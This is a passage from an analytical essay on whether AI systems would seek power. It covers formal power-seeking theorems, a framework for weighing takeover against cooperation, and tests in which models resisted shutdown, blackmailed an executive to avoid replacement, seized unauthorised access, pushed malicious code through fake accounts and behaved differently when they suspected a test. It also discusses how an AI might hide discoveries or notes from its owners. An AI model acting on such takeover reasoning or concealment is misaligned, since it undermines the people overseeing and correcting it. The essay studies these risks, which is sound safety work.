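If *a* is 10, *g* is 3 and *r* is 5, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 87%. If the AI needs people less, so that *g* falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to 70%. If people also hold more of what it wants, so that *r* rises to 20, the threshold drops to 35%.

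Getting rich could make an AI more cautious, because it would have more to lose. If *a* were 1,000, *g* 0.5 and *r* 5, it would need a chance of success above 99.5% for an attack to be worthwhile. But a richer AI could also buy better weapons and more allies, which would raise its chance of success. If it were certain to win, only *g* and *r* would matter, and it would attack whenever people's resources were worth more to it than trade with them. The calculation leaves out the damage a war would do, which would favour trade, and any concern the AI had for people.

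The proposal also fits poorly with the view that AI won't hold power of its own. An AI that could own a chip factory would no longer need a shell company or a human go-between, and its wealth could grow for as long as it kept winning customers. The proposal therefore better supports the claim that AI might gain power peacefully than the claim that it would gain none. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights they propose wouldn't rule out a catastrophic conflict, and they think AI systems would need legal duties too.

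### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether AI systems would seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more observations resolved the uncertainty. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the mathematical theorems that people often cite as evidence for power-seeking. But even if AI systems turned out not to want power, an ambitious person could still use them to carry out a coup, and gradual disempowerment could still happen without anyone seeking power.

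People also disagree about how feasible each route to power is. The technological route depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%. Both think even 20% is high enough that the world needs a plan. The political and economic routes depend more on what people allow, and an AI could make progress on them without an intelligence explosion.

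It is also unclear whether one kind of power would bring the others. In Bostrom's account, an AI that improved itself would go on to gain the other kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that an AI would have to win trust again in each new setting, so a hospital that let it read scans wouldn't let it set the budget on that basis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a shortcut, in which whoever controls the best AI uses it to take control of the army and then the state.

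The last disagreement is about whether people could take power back. Narayanan and Kapoor want systems whose actions people can reverse, and they expect institutions to notice trouble and respond. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a coup's leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, since strikes and civil disobedience lose their force once AI does the work. If people couldn't take power back from AI systems, their future would depend on how those systems treated them. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what that treatment would be, including how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

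## Whether AI systems seek power

The theorems that Thorstad criticises are the most precise argument for instrumental convergence. They describe imaginary agents in very simple worlds, so most of the debate is about how well they apply to the AI systems that companies train and sell. Researchers have also begun to test whether real models seek power, by putting them in situations where they could take power that nobody meant them to have.

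### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) imagined an agent in a small world. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a room in a building, and chooses an action that leads to another state. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what an observer could predict about the agent without knowing its reward function.

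They define the power that an agent has in a state as

POWER<sub>*D*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E<sub>*R*∼*D*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, and *R*(*s*) is the reward that the reward function *R* gives that state. *D* gives the probability of each reward function the agent might have, and E is the average over them. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value. *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards reduced by *γ*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. They multiply by (1 − *γ*) / *γ* to turn a total that could grow without limit into an average per step. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state if it could collect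 a lot of reward from there under many of the reward functions it might have.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. Going right leads to a junction, from which it can reach any one of three other end states. Each end state gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the score of the one it ends up in. All four are equally likely to have the highest score, so going right is best three times in four. By the formula, the agent's power is 1/2 in the left-hand state, the average of one random score, and 3/4 at the junction, the average of the highest of three.

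The scores don't have to be random and can be any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and 18 of these put the highest number on the right. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They shuffle which states get which scores in a reward function, then count how many of the shuffled versions favour each move.

Turner and colleagues prove that if shutdown is a state with no way out, most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states favour staying switched on. The proof applies to agents that care as much about the distant future as about the present. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations.

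"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense, but doesn't prove it. The paper has no formal account yet of when seeking power in its sense would disempower other agents, and it gives an example of a world in which heading for the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. It also acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, so a function made by shuffling rewards among states is a poor guess at what a real system will have.

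Real systems are not perfect optimisers either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced the assumption of perfect optimisation with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings can change what it picks. In one of their examples, a rule has a setting from 1 to 6. It picks A at 1 and B at any other number, so five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that picks A at every setting is not retargetable.

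Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetable decision-makers, whose goals can be changed by adjusting their settings, tend across those settings to reach outcomes in the larger set, which is usually the set where they stay alive. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this work and applies it to agents that learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

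Modern AI plausibly meets the condition, since companies use much the same training methods to make a system that writes code and one that books flights. But companies choose the settings to get the behaviour they want, rather than at random, so how accurately they can do this matters more than the share of all settings that lead to power-seeking.

### Keeping options open and taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an argument for catastrophe needs much more than the claim that power is useful. It must also show that AI systems would pursue so much power that people would permanently lose control. As an example, he says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Like Levinstein and Rushing, he adds that most people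 don't want that much power.

A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't fill this gap. Thorstad argues that it would at most explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would resist their attempts to stop it.

Thorstad also questions whether counting states helps predict what an agent will do. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move around inside Dreamland forever but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real AI systems would behave that way, engineers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, then the number of states is also a bad guide to how they would treat shutdown.

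This objection is very hard to answer if the argument relies on counting alone. A defender could appeal instead to what training rewards. Companies train agents to finish software projects and make sales, and every part of Dreamland would be equally useless to an agent with goals like those. That seems right, but it is a claim about training, and an argument that relies on it depends little on the theorem.

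Thorstad's last objection is that counting shuffled versions of an agent's values doesn't show how the agent is likely to act. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the shuffled versions would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The same might be true of an AI that learned about morality from an enormous amount of human writing.

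Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad offers this as evidence that AI systems might act morally, but the evidence is weak because a system can describe the right action without taking it. His stronger argument is that the standard examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests.

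Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to another assumption in the example with two moves, that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Real agents can also care about how they get there. For example, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to turn people into computers. Gallow therefore gives his imaginary agent random desires about every detail of each possible future, including its own actions. In any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between seizing a factory and leaving it alone.

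Gallow does find some tendencies when the agent faces longer sequences of choices. The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. The last tendency is consistent with the work of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it is far from wanting to survive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because many plans begin with playing and only one begins with stopping.

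Taking power from people could leave an agent with fewer choices to make, because people constantly force one another to make decisions. A tendency can also be real but tiny. For example, a person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

An AI's tendency to keep its present desires is the most worrying of these findings, since an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to stop people from changing them. Gallow accepts this but doubts that the tendency would outweigh everything else in a real decision. He takes the assumption that desires are random from Bostrom's argument and doesn't defend it himself. His result therefore shows that ignorance about an AI's goals doesn't support a confident prediction of disaster, but it doesn't show that the goals AI gets from training are safe.

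*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes the agent could bring about and how likely it could make them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, almost any agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get there.

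Real choices can rarely be ranked by how many options they leave open. A career in politics opens some possibilities that a career in medicine closes, and vice versa, so neither can be said to offer more. Having more options also doesn't always make a path more likely to be chosen. In an example from Tarsney, one path offers two gambles and the other only one, yet an agent with random goals is equally likely to take either path, because the extra gamble appeals only to agents that would have chosen that path anyway.

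The comparison becomes easier for an agent close to absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so it would have every option that any other position offers. Agents with almost any goal would therefore do better in that position, provided they could reach it with little effort or risk. The theory thus predicts more about an AI system that is nearly able to take over than about the systems that exist today.

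### Weighing a takeover against cooperation

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an AI would choose to seek power, given its other options. He focuses on AI taking over the world, but the same reasoning applies to smaller acts such as resisting shutdown.

To seek a takeover, an AI has to make plans, act on them, stick to them, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It also has to care about results in the world over a long enough period. If an AI only wants to bring somebody coffee in the next five minutes, a month-long takeover would not help.

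Its decision then depends on five things. They are how much it would value the world after a successful takeover (*S*), how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (*I*, for what Carlsmith calls inhibition), its chance of success (*p*), the value of a failed attempt (*F*), and the value of its best cooperative option (*C*). If it weighs them as a gambler would, it tries to take over when

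*p* × (*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and cooperation at 60, because people give it interesting work and listen to some of its requests. It dislikes lying and hurting people, which reduces the value of a successful takeover by 20, to 80. If the attempt failed, people would retrain it to want something else, an outcome it values at −40. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is less than 60, so the AI cooperates. It would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above about 83%. The table shows how this threshold changes when one of the values changes.

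| What changes | The AI gains by trying if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| Cooperation is worth 30 | 58% |
| Cooperation is worth 75 | 96% |
| The AI doesn't mind lying or hurting people | 71% |
| The AI minds it much more, at a cost of 50 | No chance is high enough |
| Failure is worth 0, because people only switch it off | 75% |

Smaller acts can be worth trying with a much lower chance of success. Suppose the same AI could keep some extra computing power for itself, and its situation would be worth 65 to it if nobody noticed and 55 if somebody did. It would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of going unnoticed was above 50%. So a system that takes small things it shouldn't have would not necessarily gamble everything on a takeover.

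Carlsmith uses the framework to show that the older arguments assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily, in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 100%, so how bad failure would be hardly affects its decision, and it can choose a method that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for a world it controls is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom, for instance, imagined an AI that wanted to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to keep checking that it really had made one.

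That story depends on takeover requiring almost no effort or sacrifice. Carlsmith compares the AI to a person who wants a paperclip and also wants to spend the week with their family. This person would stay at home and accept a little doubt about getting the paperclip rather than spend a month trying to conquer the world. If takeover is difficult, an AI's other motives can easily determine whether it tries. People can influence several of the factors in that decision, for example by treating the AI better or by making a takeover less likely to succeed.

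Matthew Barnett replied that *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* seemed to leave out his main reason for worrying less, which is that a violent takeover has downsides for the AI. Most of these do fit into the framework, as damage to the world the AI would inherit or as the consequences of failing. Another reader thought that if people relied on a very capable AI to help build its successors, and had no dependable way to check its work, the AI's incentives were unlikely to favour cooperation.

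No one can measure these values in a real system, and present models may not weigh their options this way. Experiments can only show what a model does when it has a chance to gain some power.

### What models have done in tests

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure whether AI systems seek power. It introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which an AI chooses the main character's actions. GPT-4 labelled more than half a million scenes, recording among other things whether a choice brought the character wealth or influence over others. The games therefore covered economic and political power, though only in fiction. Agents trained only to score points tended to seek power and harm people, and steering them towards better conduct usually lowered their scores somewhat. But a game's writer may have intended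 the player to seek power, for example by pursuing a throne, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have.

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Interfering gave the model a little more technological power, in the form of control over the machine it was using.

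The model may have resisted shutdown only in order to finish the maths problems. Encouragingly, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made it clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. Their explanation is less sinister than a survival instinct, but it is close to Russell's example of the coffee robot, which also stays on only to finish its job.

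*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models would use a crude form of political power: leverage over the person making a decision. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In a version where the replacement would also pursue a different goal, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real workplace, because the researchers deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. They do show that models from competing companies, with different training, would resort to blackmail.

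All these models are now old. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no evidence that models were trying to copy themselves without prompting. But some of AISI's tests have since produced more serious incidents than any of the staged ones.

In one case, AISI tested a model on a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from a service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Again, the power was technological, and the model seems to have sought it in order to complete a task.

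The worst incident came in July 2026. AISI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5, during another hacking evaluation, submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. The model tried to gain control of software by influencing a person, which is a small example of converting one kind of power into another.

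The incident fits the theory of instrumental convergence better than the idea that the model had hidden goals of its own. Mythos 5 turned to unauthorised means to achieve a goal that people had given it, as the theory predicts, but nothing in the incident suggests that it was seeking power beyond the exercise.

The follow-up investigation also weakens Thorstad's point about moral understanding. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model through simulated versions of the incident. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So it could answer a moral question correctly and still act against its answer. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

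Newer models have behaved better in tests, but this may not mean that training has removed the tendency to seek power. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models improved because of their training or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

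### Models that suspect a test

An AI system's behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if it can recognise that it is being tested. This problem is getting worse as models become better at recognising tests.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has tried to measure whether this suspicion affects what its models do. Its investigators examine a model's internal workings as well as its words, and a second AI rates each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, were rated 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier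 models.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. This matters a great deal for interpreting a low rate of bad behaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 runs out of 100 and takes something it shouldn't in 3. If suspicion makes no difference, 3% is a fair estimate of what it would do in ordinary use. But if all 3 bad runs were among the 4 in which it suspected nothing, the rate that matters is 75%. Four runs are also far too few to settle which is true.

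Earlier evidence shows that a model's behavior can differ greatly depending on whether it says a situation is real or a test. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, but the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else about those runs might explain part of it.

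Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes nothing is real. The July incident supports this recommendation because the maintainer was a real person, and a model that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could do so again outside a test.

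A bad test result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. A model that seizes access during a test has shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances, but one that leaves the access alone may have done so either because it respects the limits or because it thought it was being watched. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare its behaviour at different levels of suspicion, or study it in real use. Studying it in real use may get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

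On Tarsney's and Carlsmith's accounts, an AI has the strongest reason to seek power when it can gain a great deal of it at little risk. No responsible researcher can offer a model that opportunity, so this problem would remain even if tests were better disguised. An extra hour on a computer and leverage over one executive are small gains with a good chance of discovery. A model might turn both down because it doesn't want power, or because it correctly judges that the gains aren't worth the risk.

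## What AI can do today in research and invention

On the technology-first view, an AI would make discoveries that people can't match, use some to improve AI itself, and eventually turn others into machines or weapons. In 2026 AI systems got a long way with the first step, at least in mathematics. They did less well at AI research, and they still depended heavily on people for laboratory work.

### Mathematics, and what people contributed

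Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers are below a given number. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. For more than 160 years nobody could prove the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A long computer proof can go wrong by proving something slightly different from what its author meant, so volunteers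 put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof-checking programs then accepted the whole argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that he also checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the corresponding setting in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that amazed him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented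 mathematician had guided the work for months.

Marcus is probably right about this proof, but people contributed much less to some other results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and told it to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other AI agents that worked on parts of the problem. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related bound, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request.

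On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. The company says that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost every one of them (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math*, a critical review by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

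The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, enough to pay a mathematician for a month or two at most.

The results also drew on earlier human work. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks and two papers based on it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He had used the trick in unexpected places himself, but had not thought of applying it to these problems.

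djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One might suspect that AI mostly finds odd exceptions that refute a conjecture, which can be easier than proving one. But among the top 300 problems these counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

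It is much less clear how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. He adds that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

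### AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

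This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, because people can test training methods. The time and compute each test takes may explain part of the difference. A model can use Lean to check an argument with very little of either, find where it fails and try again thousands of times. Testing a training method takes more, because the model has to train something with it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from work that human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. An agent can evidently build and run an experiment without being able to tell whether the experiment answers the question.

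These findings are consistent with AI already writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, because people still have to decide what the code should do and whether an experiment is worth a week on expensive chips. If writing code took up 40% of a researcher's week and AI reduced that time to zero, she would get through about 1.7 times as much research. That would be a large gain for any company, but far less than the explosive speed-up that the technology-first view depends on.

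Both tests were small, and the companies may be further along than outsiders can measure. OpenAI's October results in mathematics, for example, came from a model it had not released. Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A company that handed its research to such systems would therefore need people, or at least other systems, to repeat the experiments, which would take up some of the time it had hoped to save.

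### Flaws in software

Hacking is more like mathematics than AI research is, because an AI can often run a program and see immediately whether an attack works. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

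In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a post on a security firm's blog, Elze (2026) calls the model very good at finding bugs. He also complains that his industry treats every new tool as if the old rules no longer applied, and forgets how attackers get into organisations. Many break-ins start with a stolen password or an employee who clicks on a malicious link, and a better bug-finder changes little about those.

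AI could also help attackers by letting them make many more attempts. When a worm or a network of hijacked computers attacks a target today, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed (Lohn 2026, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*). Intelligent attackers could make every attempt different and learn from failures. Lohn nevertheless finds that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

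Suppose an attacker has to get past several independent defences, each stopping nine attempts in ten. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt gets through.

| Number of defences | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 4 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each extra defence cancels a tenfold increase in attempts, and adding a defence is usually cheaper than making ten times as many attacks. But this works only if the defences are independent and cover every way in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) stresses that a defender has to account for every path, because an attacker needs only one that works. A forgotten server with a single defence would let in one attempt in ten, however well the owner had protected everything else.

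Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws before attackers do, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Repairs have been slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to understand each report and make sure that the repair doesn't break something else.

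A more lasting defence is to prove that a program doesn't have a certain kind of flaw. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. It sometimes had to fix bugs before the proofs would work. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, so few projects had the resources for such proofs. The proofs cover only the properties that somebody thought to state, and they can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Still, they give defenders an advantage attackers can't match, because even a highly skilled attacker can't exploit a flaw the program doesn't have.

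### Laboratories, drugs and materials

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields, according to Axios. He reasons that many aspects of science combine engineering and mathematics. Many also involve growing cells or heating powders and then waiting.

Robots can do some of this work. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robot arms mixed and heated the powders, and software then interpreted X-ray measurements to decide whether each attempt had worked. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements the following year and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials. The robots had worked, but the automatic interpretation was unreliable.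 Chemists have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically, so other experts had to find the mistake.

AI that thinks faster can save only a little of the total time it takes to develop a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had a candidate ready for safety studies in only about 18 months, but it published the first results from patients with the disease roughly four years later, in 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and those on the highest dose could breathe out somewhat more air at the end. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Larger trials will need hundreds of volunteers, and AI can't shorten the treatment period.

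Instructions from an AI don't make up for a lack of practical skill either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones may be better at teaching. But an AI trying to build something in secret would still have to get skilled workers, or robots much more versatile than the A-Lab's, from someone else.

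### The difference between discovering and controlling

Williams recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computers to work on the problem. The actual proof came from a mathematician and an AI working at an ordinary company. This shows that an AI can help make a major discovery without gaining control of anything, though it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

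Mathematics gives its discoverers little power because anyone can use a theorem once it is public. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects uses to follow if people come to understand the ideas, which could take a while. The Clay Mathematics Institute predicts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the Riemann proof will be arduous. Rubinstein's guide to the proof is already 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen of its main steps without proving them.

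DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that automated proofs may even slow understanding. In their view, a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the limited attention available for this. They are too dismissive of the proofs themselves, since a correct proof settles a question even if it is unpleasant to read. Their point about attention is more serious. As Aaronson notes, the alternative to human understanding is to let AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

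An AI could come to hold power over its discoveries if people needed that AI to use them. People can rely on the Riemann proof without relying on Claude, because independent programs have checked it. But if only one AI could operate a chip-making process, people would depend on that AI to make chips with it.

For now, people decide what happens to the discoveries. OpenAI chose which results to release, and Leech and colleagues note that it published its prompts for only ten. People also argue over the credit. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Williams writes that Buckmaster and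 Alpöge announced a stronger result in November, so OpenAI's lead on one of the most prestigious problems in mathematics lasted about two months.

A discovery that stayed secret would bring much more power. Someone who alone knew how to break a common form of encryption, for instance, could read other people's messages until those people noticed and changed their encryption. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, The Information has reported that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. People at an invitation-only meeting at MIT reportedly discussed the results before Anthropic announced them. If the report is right, a few people, not the AI that found the flaws, controlled who learned of them and when.

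To hold that power itself, an AI would have to keep such a discovery from its owners. Anthropic says that Claude, after its earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, instead volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Secrecy would be difficult because a model doesn't normally remember one run during the next unless something saves its notes, and those notes usually sit on computers that its developer or user controls. The model would have to disguise the notes or store them elsewhere. Storing them elsewhere is no longer far-fetched, because Mythos 5 created accounts on outside services without permission during a test.

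The AI would then need a way to use its discovery. A software flaw that only the AI knew about could bring it money or computing power within hours, but a secret design for a better chip would be useless without a factory. Hidden discoveries are therefore most dangerous in software, where AI is already strong and people can't always tell who is behind an attack.

Karnofsky expects people to put AI systems in charge of factories and laboratories. An AI running one could gain control of it simply because the owners stopped learning how their own process worked, as long as no competitor's model could take over. A company could find out how close it was to that point by having its engineers run the process for a week with the AI switched off.

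## How far AI can sway voters, officials and culture

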